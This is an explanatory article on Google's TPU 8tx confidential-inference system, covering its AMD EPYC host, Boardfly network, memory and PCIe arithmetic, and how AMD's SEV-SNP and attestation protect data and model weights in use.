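# Google's TPU 8tx and its switch from Arm hosts to AMD EPYC processors

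## What Google announced and the ideas behind it

Google announced TPU 8tx, a computer system for running and training AI models, on 9 November 2026. It combines Google's own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), with server processors from the American chipmaker AMD. Its selling point is confidentiality. Google intends the system to prevent whoever operates the machines, including Google, from accessing a customer's data and models, even while the machines are processing them.

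Google announced TPU 8i Max on the same day as TPU 8tx. Both extend a family it introduced seven months earlier, at the Google Cloud Next conference in April, with TPU 8t for training large models and TPU 8i for running them. That makes four TPU systems in a single year, as Vahdat (2026) notes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. Google's chip unit used to release one new processor every two years, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Slashdot's *Google Unveils Two New Specialized AI Chips to Widen Its Challenge* (2026).

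Neither of the November systems contains a new chip, which helps explain the faster pace. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, told Bloomberg that both are existing silicon reconfigured for tasks that customers had requested. TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, for models that have to take in a very large amount of text or code at once. TPU 8tx keeps the accelerator chip of the 8t but changes the host processor, which is the general-purpose CPU that runs each server, and the network between the chips. Its host is a 5th Gen EPYC, AMD's server processor, instead of Axion, the Google-designed CPU used in TPU 8t and 8i.

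Google had only recently replaced outside suppliers' host processors with its own. When the company presented the first two systems in April, heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* listed the absence of AMD and Intel as a novelty, since no earlier TPU had used Google's own Arm processors. By November, one of the four systems used AMD again, and Google has not directly said why.

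### Who the system is for

Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, describes TPU 8tx as "optimized for secure and confidential inference" and "also great for small-scale training". Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. Google is targeting "regulated enterprises and governments" that run advanced or privately owned models, and autonomous agents built on them, next to their most sensitive data.

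AMD's statement, which *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces at length, gives a slightly different list of uses, namely inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of specialised data. Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt tasks and adjusts it according to how well the attempts score. The two lists are broadly compatible, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are usually small compared with the initial training of a large model, for which Google offers TPU 8t in groups of up to 9,600 chips. Google's pitch, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, is that an organisation could fine-tune a model, distill it (train a smaller model to imitate it) and train agents on private data without moving that data between clusters.

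It is less clear where these machines will be installed. AMD calls TPU 8tx a cloud system, and Google presents it as part of its cloud range. LeMagIT's *Puces IA : Google élargit sa gamme de TPU, pour les entreprises* (2026) describes the two November systems as aimed more at private data centres than at the cloud. A remark to reporters by Mark Lohmeyer, Google's vice-president for AI and computing infrastructure, partly supports that reading. He said Google will let select customers install TPU 8tx in their own data centres, according to TechRadar, which cites the trade publication Data Center Knowledge. But an offer limited to select customers is narrower than LeMagIT's summary suggests.

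An AI developer that lets a bank run its model on the bank's premises may well need protection from the building's operator, because its most valuable asset is on hardware that somebody else controls.

### TPUs, host processors and instruction sets

Most of the computation in a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, is multiplying large tables of numbers. Some of these numbers are the model's weights, which are set during training, and the rest represent the text or image it is processing. Google designed the first TPUs more than a decade ago to do this arithmetic for its own voice recognition and translation services. Vahdat says TPUs now have nearly 100 customers, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities.

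The core of the chip is a systolic array, a grid of thousands of small arithmetic units. An ordinary processor keeps fetching numbers from memory, multiplying them and writing the results back. In the grid, each unit multiplies the number that arrives from its neighbour, adds the product to a running total and passes its data along, so the chip reads a value from memory once and uses it many times. Google Cloud also points to reduced precision. The chip can work with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which take fewer resources to move and multiply, and AI models lose little accuracy from the rounding.

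Because of this specialisation, a TPU is poorly suited to starting up a server, reading files from storage or handling requests from the internet, so a host processor does that work. AMD describes the host's work as preparing data, coordinating workloads and managing communication with the accelerators. 박 (2026), in *AMD, 구글 AI 반도체에 서버용 CPU 공급…AI 인프라 협력 확대*, compares it to the work of a conductor, who brings in each section of the orchestra at the right moment.

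When a user sends a question to a model, it goes first to the host, which splits the text into pieces, converts them to numbers, queues the job and sends the numbers to the TPU over a link called PCIe. The TPU holds the model's weights in fast memory beside the chip. It returns its results over the same link, and the host converts them back to text. In this kind of arrangement, the weights also pass through the host when the model is first loaded. The questions, answers and weights therefore all spend time in the host's memory, so they can be exposed if the host is badly protected, even if the TPU is secure.

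Axion and EPYC use different instruction sets. An instruction set is the fixed list of basic operations a processor can execute, each with its own binary code. EPYC uses x86, which Intel created and which both Intel and AMD use in their processors. Axion uses the instruction set of Arm, a British company that licenses its designs to others. Such a licence allowed Google to build Axion, its own server CPU, around Arm's Neoverse V2 core. Google unveiled Axion in 2024.

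A program compiled for Arm processors will not run directly on x86 processors such as EPYC, or vice versa. Often the developer only has to recompile the source code. Older software, or software whose source code the customer does not have, can be much harder to move, and AMD lists "x86 software compatibility" among its contributions to TPU 8tx. Confidentiality depends on circuits and firmware that a manufacturer adds to a particular design, so the instruction set alone does not determine how secure a processor is. AMD's current version of these features is called SEV-SNP.

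### Stored, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest is stored on a disk, data in transit is moving across a network, and data in use is in a processor or its working memory while a program operates on it. Encryption has covered data at rest and in transit for decades. Data in use is harder to protect because a system normally has to decrypt it before an AI model can process it, as Dotson (2026) explains in a report on the launch, *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*.

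Encryption turns a number into another that looks random, and multiplying two encrypted numbers in the ordinary way gives a result with no useful relation to the originals. Homomorphic encryption does allow calculation on encrypted data, but it is still far too slow for large AI models. So the program decrypts the data, computes, and encrypts the result. During the computation, the unencrypted data is in memory, usually along with the decryption key.

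A hospital might fine-tune a language model on its patient records to summarise case histories for its doctors, and run the model on rented machines. It has to protect both the records and the model, since a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. The hospital encrypts both on disk, and a doctor's question travels to the data centre over an encrypted connection. But the host then decrypts the question, the patient's history and the model's weights, and after that the hospital depends on the good conduct and competence of people outside it.

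The first of them are the cloud operator's administrators, who control the servers. The second are the developers of the hypervisor, the operator's software that divides one physical server into virtual machines for different customers. On a conventional server the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs, so an attacker who breaks into it, perhaps from a virtual machine rented on the same server, can read the hospital's memory too. Technicians with physical access to the equipment are also a risk, as are another company's staff if the operator keeps its servers in that company's building. A court could also order the operator to hand over whatever it can read. The hospital has contracts and audits to hold these parties to their promises, but nothing that physically stops them from reading its data.

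Confidential computing is an attempt to supply that missing barrier by using hardware to protect data while it is being processed, including from the operator of the machine. The usual building block is the confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the hypervisor cannot obtain. This moves much of the hospital's trust to the companies that designed the processor and wrote its firmware. Before sending anything secret, the hospital can also request a signed report from the hardware showing which device and software are running, a step called attestation.

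In July 2020, AMD and Google Cloud announced a test version of Google's first Confidential VMs, which ran on 2nd Gen EPYC processors. They said the VMs encrypted data in use, while earlier services had encrypted it only at rest and in transit (AMD, 2020). The November 2026 announcement adds a promise to bring a TPU inside the protected area.

### What Google and AMD claim

Google's central claim, as quoted by TechRadar, is that TPU 8tx keeps sensitive data and model weights "protected and isolated even while in active use". In a comment reported by Gibson, Lohmeyer said that companies using AI agents want to be sure their intellectual property and data "stay private, even from the underlying infrastructure". That infrastructure is Google's own, so the promise includes keeping customers' data private from Google's systems. AMD describes the feature as "hardware-enforced confidential computing",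 meaning that circuits in the machine block access, whereas a conventional cloud relies on the operator's rules and software. Both companies call TPU 8tx the first cloud TPU system to offer it.

That "first" applies only to TPUs. Google already rents out confidential Nvidia GPUs, so customers could get protected AI hardware before November.

Some press coverage made the protection sound simpler than AMD does. Kitson (2026), in *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition*, writes that the AMD processor enables encryption "directly at the hardware level", and according to the Quartz report on Slashdot, the system encrypts data at the chip level. AMD says that prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the host's memory and on their way to the accelerator. While the TPU is computing, AMD promises "hardware isolation", which means that the hardware blocks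 outside access to the data, whether or not the data is encrypted. Google's phrase, "protected and isolated", could also describe either encrypted or unencrypted data.

Google also says that TPU 8tx has up to two times lower latency than TPU 8t, with a near-zero performance penalty. The Reuters report in Dunya News' *Google unveils new AI chip variants as cloud demand surges* (2026) inaccurately describes this as up to twice the speed of "the previous version". Latency is the delay before a result arrives. Halving it makes a single answer come sooner, which matters for a chatbot or an agent, but does not double the amount of work the system completes in an hour. TPU 8t is also a variant with the same accelerator silicon, not a predecessor, so the gain probably comes from Boardfly, a different network that TPU 8tx shares with TPU 8i.

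### What remains unpublished

Three days after the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reported that Google had given no specifications, prices or shipping dates for either new system. Its comparison of the four TPU systems lists "Not stated" for TPU 8tx's peak computing speed, memory size and bandwidth, and on-chip memory. TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t, so the published figures for the 8t are a reasonable guide, though using them means guessing how Google will configure the finished product. TechRadar notes that key security details are also missing, which matters more to the intended buyers. A hospital could not yet use public information to estimate the price of using TPU 8tx or check the protection it offers.

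AMD and Google seem to disagree about whether TPU 8tx is in use yet. AMD says its processors are "now powering" the system. Google Cloud marks it "Coming soon", and still marks the two systems from April the same way. The newest TPU it lists as generally available is Ironwood, from the previous generation. EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, used the future tense.

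Bloomberg's reporting largely clears this up. Kitson, citing Bloomberg, says Google has scheduled the launch for next year, meaning 2027. Quartz gives the same year, but it also relies on Bloomberg, so it adds little independent confirmation. A separate report by the hardware site ServeTheHome, cited by TechRadar, links the choice of processor to a 2027 schedule for testing the system and approving it for service. Most plausibly, AMD's present tense refers to machines that Google is already building or testing, and customers will get access in 2027. New customers may have to wait longer because Google's entire existing stock of TPUs is already reserved.

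## The accelerator, network and host in a TPU 8tx

TPU 8tx combines the accelerator chip from TPU 8t, the network layout from TPU 8i and an existing AMD host processor. Google has published no specifications for 8tx, so most of the numbers below describe 8t and 8i, the two systems from April.

### The accelerator

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists the TPU 8t chip's peak speed as 12.6 petaflops, or 12.6 million billion calculations per second. That speed is for FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits. Google says FP4 doubles the throughput of the chip's matrix unit, so the peak for 8-bit numbers is presumably about half as high.

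An FP4 number has four bits, so it can take at most 16 values. In the most common version of the format, these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. A model's weights need finer steps, so software usually keeps a scale factor for each small block of weights and stores each weight as a multiple of it. With a scale factor of 0.01, a weight of 0.0287 becomes 3 × 0.01, or 0.03. Large models generally work well despite many small errors of this kind. The chip's 216 GB of HBM could hold 432 billion weights in FP4, but only 108 billion in a 16-bit format. The limit is lower in practice because the scale factors and users' conversations also take up memory.

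HBM consists of stacked memory chips in the same package as the processor. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, the memory is HBM3E and the processor is made on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's N3 family of processes. The processor can read from the HBM at 6,528 GB per second. It also has 128 MB of memory on the chip itself, which is much faster but holds less than a thousandth as much.

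Memory bandwidth often limits inference more than the 12.6 petaflops of compute does. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight used in the calculation. If the weights fill all 216 GB and the model uses them all, each read takes 216 GB / 6,528 GB/s = 0.033 seconds, so a user gets at most about 30 tokens per second.

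The chip can make better use of each weight it reads from memory by serving many users at once. One byte holds two FP4 weights, and each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so each byte needs four operations per token. The chip could do about 1,930 operations in the time it takes to read that byte. It would have to process roughly 480 tokens at once, each for a different user, to keep its arithmetic units busy. The equivalent figure for TPU 8i is about 290 tokens.

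The 8t chip is a slightly odd basis for a system that Google has optimised for inference. The 8i has a third more HBM, almost a third more memory bandwidth and three times as much on-chip memory, while the 8t is only 25% faster at peak arithmetic. Google may have chosen the 8t because it also wants customers to train on TPU 8tx, and fine-tuning benefits more from fast arithmetic because it processes many tokens together.

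TechRadar, citing the Taiwanese outlet INSIDE, reports that the TPU 8tx chip has the same 12.6 petaflops and 216 GB of HBM as the 8t. Tom's Hardware lists both figures as not stated. The accounts are compatible if INSIDE carried over the published 8t figures. Both systems use the same silicon, so the on-chip memory is very likely the same. The peak speed is fairly likely to be the same too, although Google could run the chip at a different clock rate. HBM sits beside the processor, so Google could fit a different amount, but nobody has reported that it did.

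### The network

The largest models need more memory than one chip has, so many chips have to share the work and exchange results. TPU 8t chips do this over a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid in which each chip has a direct link to its six neighbours: left and right, front and back, above and below. The last chip in every row links back to the first, forming a ring. A message between distant chips passes through the ones in between, and each step from one chip to the next is called a hop.

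Gupta and Mugazambi calculate the longest path between chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus of 1,024 chips. Messages can travel either way around a ring, so the farthest chip is four hops away in a ring of eight and eight hops away in a ring of 16. The longest path is therefore 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops, and the average is about 8. In large-scale training, chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, so these distances have little effect, and the torus can grow to the 9,600 chips of a full TPU 8t system.

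Boardfly, the layout of TPU 8i and 8tx, has more direct links between distant chips. Gupta and Mugazambi describe three levels in the 8i version:

- A board holds four chips and has 16 links to the outside.
- A group consists of eight boards, and copper cables connect each board directly to the seven others. This takes up 11 of each board's 16 links.
- A pod consists of 36 groups, with optical links between them. It contains 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active.

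The copper cables leave five links free on each board, or 40 per group, which is enough for a direct optical link to each of the other 35 groups. A message between groups takes at most three hops inside its own group to reach the chip with the right optical link, one hop to the destination group, and three more inside that group. The total of seven matches the maximum Google gives for the pod. Even Boardfly's longest path is shorter than the average path in a torus with the same number of active chips.

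Google has not explained how it fits the 8t chip, which it designed for a torus, into this layout. The two designs seem to need a similar number of links per chip. A torus chip needs six. A Boardfly chip needs four links off its board on average, plus two or three to the other chips on the board, depending on whether they form a ring or all connect to each other. Google's description mentions both arrangements. Google may therefore have been able to rewire the system without changing the silicon.

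Boardfly also limits how large the system can be. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat puts a full TPU 8t system at 121 exaflops. If a TPU 8tx pod has 1,024 active chips, like an 8i pod, and each reaches 12.6 petaflops, the total is about 12.9 exaflops, roughly a tenth as much. This fits Google's description of 8tx as a system for small-scale training.

### Why fewer hops shorten the wait

Many current models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so any chip may have to send data to any other. The messages are often small, so the number of hops can matter more than link capacity. The model has to finish one token before it can calculate the next, so the delays add up.

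If a model has 60 layers and its chips exchange data twice in each layer, every token requires 120 exchanges. If each hop takes half a microsecond, an assumed figure for illustration, an exchange over the longest path takes 8 microseconds in the torus and 3.5 in Boardfly. At that rate, a user waiting for a 1,000-token answer spends 0.96 seconds waiting for the network in the torus and 0.42 seconds in Boardfly. An agent that produces ten such answers in a row would save more than five seconds with Boardfly.

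ServerNews' *Google представила ИИ-ускорители TPU 8tx и TPU 8i Max* (2026), which closely follows Google's announcement, links the claim of up to two times lower latency than TPU 8t to Boardfly and multi-step agents. In April, Gupta and Mugazambi credited Boardfly with up to 50% better latency on communication-heavy workloads. A 50% cut is the same as "two times lower", so the November claim may be the April one applied to a different chip.

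The "up to" figure is a maximum, and the actual reduction depends on how much of the total delay the network causes. Going from 16 hops to seven shortens the longest path by 56%. If the network delay shrinks in proportion and nothing else changes, the total delay halves only if the network originally caused about 89% of it. If the network caused 30%, the total falls by about 17%. Google has not said which model or workload it used for the comparison.

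Google also compares TPU 8tx with a system that is fairly easy to beat, since TPU 8t is designed for training. TPU 8i has the same type of network as 8tx, faster memory and a circuit called the Collectives Acceleration Engine, which combines results from the chip's cores. According to Vahdat, this circuit reduces on-chip latency by up to five times. Google does not list it among the features of the 8t chip, so TPU 8tx presumably lacks it. A customer who needs the quickest answers and does not need confidential computing would probably do better with 8i.

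The table compares the three systems. "Reported" marks the figures from INSIDE that Google has not published for 8tx.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | TPU 8tx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Large-scale training | Inference and reasoning | Confidential inference, small-scale training |
| Peak speed at FP4 | 12.6 petaflops | 10.1 petaflops | 12.6 petaflops (reported) |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB | 216 GB (reported) |
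| HBM bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s | Not stated |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB | Not stated |
| Network | 3D torus | Boardfly | Boardfly |
| Longest path, 1,024 chips | 16 hops | 7 hops | Not stated; 7 if the pod matches 8i |
| Largest system | 9,600 chips | 1,024 active chips | Not stated |
| Host processor | Axion | Axion | 5th Gen EPYC |

### One request on its way through the host

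TechRadar points out that the EPYC processors sit in their own sockets, separate from the accelerators. Dotson calls the AMD hosts "custom", but AMD mentions only its 5th Gen EPYC family. "Custom" may refer to the server Google built around the processor. The largest model in that family has 192 cores, but Google has not said which model it uses or how many accelerators each processor serves.

That ratio can affect performance. In TPU 8i, Google doubled the number of CPU hosts per server when it moved to Axion. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* says these hosts orchestrate tasks such as data input and output, and reports Google's claim that they improve overall inference performance.

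A hospital's request shows what this job involves. Suppose a doctor asks a language model to summarise a patient's history, and the model's weights are already in the TPUs' memory. Google has not described the software path for TPU 8tx, but Google Cloud names vLLM and SGLang as the main programs for serving language models on TPUs. Programs of this type handle a request roughly as follows:

1. The encrypted request arrives over the network, and a network card copies it into the host's memory. Software on the host decrypts it, checks that the sender may use the model and puts it in a queue.
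2. The host divides the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the model's vocabulary. A history of 4,500 words becomes about 6,000 tokens, which take up 24 kilobytes at four bytes each. The host also reserves space in HBM for the key-value cache, where the model keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed. Then it selects other requests to run in the same batch.
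3. The token numbers travel over the PCIe link into the TPU's memory, and in TPU 8tx the system has to protect them on the way. At full speed, 24 kilobytes take less than half a microsecond. Starting the transfer usually takes longer than the transfer itself.
4. The host sends a short command to launch the computation. It does not have to specify each multiplication, because Google's XLA compiler has already translated the model into a program for the TPU. The TPU processes the patient's history and calculates the first token of the summary.
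5. The TPU returns the number of that token over PCIe. The host looks up the corresponding text, encrypts it and sends it to the doctor.

The launch and return repeat for every further token, so a 500-token summary takes about 500 rounds. If the model is part of an agent, it may also output a request for missing data, such as a recent blood test result. A CPU then has to fetch the result from a database, and the new text goes through the same preparation as the original question.

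For this summary, the host and the TPU exchange about 26 kilobytes of token numbers, while the TPU may read more than 100 gigabytes from its own memory for each token. The link to the host carries much more data when the hospital first loads the model.

### Loading a model over PCIe

The 8t chip has a PCIe Gen5 x16 interface, which has 16 parallel lanes, according to a ServeTheHome report that TechRadar cites. AMD (2026) gives the speed of PCIe Gen5 as 32 gigabits per second, which applies to each lane in each direction. Sixteen lanes therefore carry 512 gigabits, or 64 gigabytes, per second. The link uses two of every 130 bits to synchronize the sender and receiver, which leaves about 63 GB per second in each direction.

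Assume that every TPU has one full link to itself and that the host can supply data at that speed. The time to fill the chip's memory is then:

216 GB / 63 GB per second ≈ 3.4 seconds

Once the data is there, the TPU can read all of it much faster:

216 GB / 6,528 GB per second ≈ 0.03 seconds

HBM is about 100 times as fast as the link to the host. Neither company has confirmed that each TPU in an 8tx server has its own link. If two chips shared one, filling the HBM on both would take 6.9 seconds, and if four shared one, filling all four would take 13.7 seconds. Actual transfers are also somewhat slower than 63 GB per second, because every packet carries an address and error-checking information.

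This gap is why operators want to fit a model entirely into HBM. If the weights stayed in the host's memory and crossed the link for every token, each token would take 3.4 seconds. A 500-token summary would take almost half an hour, compared with about 17 seconds from HBM.

Gupta and Mugazambi describe two functions that also let data in TPU 8t bypass the host's processor and memory. TPUDirect Storage moves data directly between storage and the TPU, and TPUDirect RDMA moves it directly between the TPU's HBM and the network cards. Google says TPUDirect Storage helps make storage access ten times faster than on the previous generation. It has not said whether TPU 8tx keeps these functions. AMD says that model weights remain encrypted in the host's memory, which suggests that at least some weights still take the slower route through the host.

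### When a faster host helps

For a model that stays in place, the loading time is negligible. If the hospital loads its model once a day, 3.4 seconds are about 0.004% of the day. But a cloud service that keeps many customers' models in storage and loads each one on demand would spend almost 6% of its time loading if it loaded a new model every minute. A newer EPYC with a faster PCIe version would not shorten the loading time, since the TPU's own interface sets the limit.

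During inference, the host's reaction time usually matters more than the link's capacity. A host might need one millisecond between tokens to read the result, update the batch and launch the next round. If each round takes the TPU 33 milliseconds, as when a single chip reads its entire HBM, the host adds only 3% to the time per token. But if an operator divides the model among many chips, each chip reads a small part of the weights and a round might take two milliseconds, so the same host adds 50%. A fast host therefore matters more with Boardfly, because a slow one could cancel much of the time that Boardfly's shorter paths save.

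More cores do little to shorten this delay, since much of the work between two tokens has to happen in sequence. In its plans for AI data centres, AMD similarly recommends high-frequency cores and fast input and output for the host nodes of GPU servers, and many power-efficient cores for separate servers where agents run their tools. Software can also hide part of the delay by preparing the next round while the TPU is still busy. According to ServerNews, Google's new XLA Serving Engine runs models in C++ after developers have trained them in Python. C++ programs usually react much faster than Python ones.

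Agents can increase the load on both the host and the link. While an agent waits for a database or another program, the operator may move the agent's key-value cache to the host's memory to make room for other users. Moving a 10 GB cache back takes about 0.16 seconds at the link's full bandwidth, which a user could notice if it happens at every step.

In training, the main risk is that the host cannot prepare data quickly enough. Gupta and Mugazambi say that Axion has removed this bottleneck and has enough capacity "so that TPUs stay fed and don't stall". Text rarely causes this problem, because a million tokens take up only about 4 MB. Images and video are more demanding, since a CPU often has to decompress and resize them first. A hospital might notice the difference between two modern server processors when training a model on hours of surgical video, but would hardly notice it when fine-tuning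 one on written records.

Neither Google nor AMD has published a comparison of EPYC and Axion as TPU hosts, and Google's latency figure does not separate the effect of the host from that of the network. For confidential inference with a model that stays loaded, both processors are probably fast enough. Speed alone is therefore a weak explanation for the change of host.

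## How EPYC processors protect data in use

TPU 8tx needs a host that can hide customers' data in memory from the software running the server. EPYC processors do this with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which AMD introduced in 2016 and has since extended in stages. The white paper *AMD SEV-SNP* (AMD, 2020) describes the first three stages and came out about a year before the first processors with the third. AMD presents what the paper describes as design goals and does not guarantee that its products fully achieve them.

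### A separate key for each virtual machine

An EPYC processor contains a second, much smaller computer, the AMD security processor. It has its own memory and encryption circuits, separate from the x86 cores that run customers' programs, and it runs firmware signed by AMD, according to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in Communications of the ACM. When a customer starts a confidential VM, a hardware random number generator produces a new key for it. The security processor manages the key, which stays in registers that no software can read, including Google's hypervisor and the customer's operating system.

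The memory controllers, the circuits that connect the processor to its memory chips, encrypt data as it leaves the processor and decrypt it as it returns. The data is unencrypted inside the processor, so the cores can compute with it as usual. If the hospital's VM writes a patient's name to memory and reads it back, it gets the name, but the hypervisor gets bytes that look random when it reads the same location.

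The controllers use the AES cipher, with 256-bit keys since the fourth EPYC generation. According to AMD's current overview of SEV, a first-generation processor can hold 15 keys and a fourth-generation processor can hold 1,006. A TPU host is unlikely to run anywhere near 1,006 VMs.

The encryption also depends on the memory address, so the same data looks different at two addresses. An attacker therefore cannot find all the patients with diabetes by searching for a repeated pattern. The encryption does not depend on when the data was written, which turned out to be a weakness, because an old encrypted copy still decrypts correctly if someone puts it back at the same address.

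A VM also has to exchange data with the outside world. The processor manages memory in 4-kilobyte pages, and the VM's operating system marks each page as private or shared. The VM's key protects only the private pages. The hypervisor and devices such as network cards can read the shared pages. A doctor's question arrives on a shared page, so it needs its own encryption, such as HTTPS. The VM copies the question to a private page and decrypts it there. A TPU needs an additional mechanism, TDISP, to access private pages.

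The hospital can run its existing x86 applications in such a VM without recompiling them. Only the operating system and the hypervisor need special support.

### Encrypted memory was not enough

The first stage, SEV, encrypts memory but leaves the registers exposed. Registers are the small storage slots inside a core that hold the data it is working on, which might include part of a password or decryption key. A hypervisor regularly interrupts a VM, for example to let another one use the core. With SEV alone, the hypervisor can then read the VM's registers, or change them before the VM resumes.

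AMD closed this gap in 2017 with SEV-ES (Encrypted State). The processor encrypts the registers before it hands control to the hypervisor. It can also detect whether someone has changed them in the meantime.

Red Hat's *Configuring RHEL on Public Cloud Platforms with AMD SEV SNP* points out that SEV-ES still leaves a VM open to attacks on the integrity of its memory. An attacker who controls the hypervisor cannot read the VM's memory but can still tamper with it.

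In a replay attack, an attacker could save an encrypted memory page containing a patient's list of allergies, then restore it after a doctor adds penicillin to the list. The AI model would then summarise the patient's history without the penicillin allergy.

A remapping attack can even reveal data. Each VM has its own page numbers, and the hypervisor keeps a table that translates them into locations in physical memory. Suppose the hospital's VM also runs a small public website, with the visiting hours on page 10 and patient records on page 11. The attacker changes the translation so that page 10 leads to the patient records, and then requests the visiting hours. When the VM's web server reads page 10, the processor decrypts the records with the VM's key, and the server sends them to the attacker.

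The third stage, SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging), blocks both attacks. It has been available since the third EPYC generation, which came out in 2021, according to Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*. AMD designed SEV and SEV-ES for a hypervisor that is "benign but vulnerable", meaning that the operator is honest but its software may have bugs. SEV-SNP instead treats the hypervisor as malicious, along with the server's BIOS, its device drivers and all other VMs. Google's promise to keep data private from its own infrastructure therefore requires SEV-SNP or an equivalent.

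### The table of page owners

SEV-SNP is meant to ensure that a VM reading a private page gets either the data it last wrote there or an error. The processor enforces this with the reverse map table, which records the owner of every page of physical memory that VMs can use. Each entry takes 16 bytes, so a host with one terabyte of memory needs about 4 GB for the table, or 0.4% of the total.

Software cannot write to this table directly. The hypervisor must use a special processor instruction to assign a page to a VM or take it back. Before the VM can use an assigned page, it must accept the page with another instruction, a step AMD calls validation.

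In the hospital's case, part of the table might look like this:

| Physical page | Owner | Page number in the VM | Validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | Hospital's VM | 10 (visiting hours) | Yes |
| 701 | Hospital's VM | 11 (patient records) | Yes |
| 702 | Hypervisor | None | No |

An attacker who controls the hypervisor could now try three things:

- **Overwriting a page.** The attacker tries to write an old copy of the patient records to physical page 701. The processor checks the owner before every write, finds that the page belongs to the VM and blocks the attempt.
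- **Redirecting to another page of the VM.** The attacker changes the hypervisor's translation so that page 10 leads to physical page 701. When the VM opens page 10, the processor finds number 11 in the table entry. The numbers do not match, so it denies access.
- **Substituting a new page.** The attacker fills physical page 702 with junk, assigns it to the VM as page 11 and redirects page 11 there. The assignment is legitimate as far as the processor is concerned, but it automatically marks the page as not validated. When the VM opens page 11, it gets an error. Its operating system has already validated a page 11, so it can recognise the attack and shut down.

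The last defence depends partly on the VM's own software. An operating system that validated page 11 a second time would let the attacker's page in. AMD suggests that a VM validate all its memory when it starts and normally refuse later additions.

The processor does not check the table when the hypervisor only reads a page, because encryption already hides the contents. If the hypervisor moves a page to disk to free up memory, the security processor attaches a cryptographic tag to it. When the page returns, the security processor uses the tag to check that nobody has changed it and makes sure it goes back to the same place in the VM.

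SEV-SNP also has some narrower, optional protections. For example, a VM normally gets from the hypervisor the amount of memory it needs to save its register state. If a malicious hypervisor gives too small a number, the VM reserves too little memory and overwrites the memory that follows. With SEV-SNP, the security processor can check the number before the VM uses it. A VM can also restrict the interrupts it accepts from the hypervisor, so that an attacker cannot interrupt it when its operating system does not expect it.

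Even with these protections, the hypervisor can pause or stop the VM at any time, because a cloud operator has to be able to regain control of its servers.

### Deciding whether to send the weights

Encryption and the table of page owners protect data only if the operator has switched them on. A remote customer cannot see this directly but can check it through attestation.

Suppose an AI developer licenses a model to the hospital, which wants to run it on a rented server. The developer has encrypted the weights, so the file can already be on the server's disk. It now has to decide whether to send the decryption key, which is only 32 bytes long if it uses 256-bit encryption. Google has not published the procedure for TPU 8tx, but on a host with SEV-SNP it would probably go roughly like this:

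1. **Measurement.** The hypervisor gives the security processor the VM's initial contents, usually the firmware that starts its operating system. These are unencrypted and must not contain secrets. The security processor calculates a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit. The hash also covers the position of each page in memory.
2. **Request.** Once the VM is running, it creates a pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt a message to the VM, but only the VM has the private key to decrypt it. The VM asks the security processor for a report and supplies a hash of the public key. The request travels over a protected channel, so the hypervisor cannot change it.
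3. **Signature.** The security processor puts both hashes into the report, together with its firmware versions and the VM's security settings. It signs the report with a key that is unique to this chip and these firmware versions.
4. **Certificates.** The developer receives the report and has to make sure that the signature comes from a real AMD processor. AMD's Key Distribution Service provides a certificate for the chip's key. An intermediate AMD key signs this certificate, and AMD's root key signs the certificate of the intermediate key. AMD publishes the two upper certificates for each EPYC generation, including Turin.
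5. **Comparison.** The developer checks that the firmware is recent enough, the security settings are right and the measurement matches the software it approved. It also calculates the hash of the VM's public key and compares it with the one in the report.
6. **Release.** If everything matches, the developer encrypts the decryption key for the weights with the VM's public key and sends it. The VM decrypts the weights in its private memory.

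If an administrator modified the startup firmware to copy the weights, the measurement would change. If the administrator imitated the procedure on an ordinary computer, the signature would lack a valid AMD certificate. If an attacker intercepted the exchange and substituted another public key, the hashes would not match.

Old firmware with a known security hole is harder to rule out, because it runs on a real AMD chip and might report a false version number. AMD therefore derives the signing key from a secret in the chip and the firmware versions. It uses hash functions that are practically impossible to reverse, so old firmware cannot calculate a newer version's key. Before SEV-SNP, customers had to rely on the version number that the firmware reported.

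SEV and SEV-ES also offered attestation only when a VM started. With SEV-SNP, a VM can request a report at any time, so the developer could ask for a new one before sending updated weights six months later.

### What the developer still has to check

The measurement covers only what is in the VM's memory when it starts. The operating system and the program that runs the model usually load from a disk afterwards. One solution is a virtual TPM, a small program that records which software the VM loads. SEV-SNP can divide a VM into four privilege levels, and the virtual TPM runs at the highest one, where malware in the operating system cannot change its records. The developer uses AMD's report to check the virtual TPM, then uses its records to check the software that loaded later.

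Attestation can identify the software but not establish that it is safe. A VM can pass every check and still leak the weights if the approved program has a function for exporting them. The hospital is also a potential risk, because SEV-SNP protects a VM from the server's operator but not from people who can log in to the VM. The developer would probably insist on supplying the VM's software and allowing nobody to log in.

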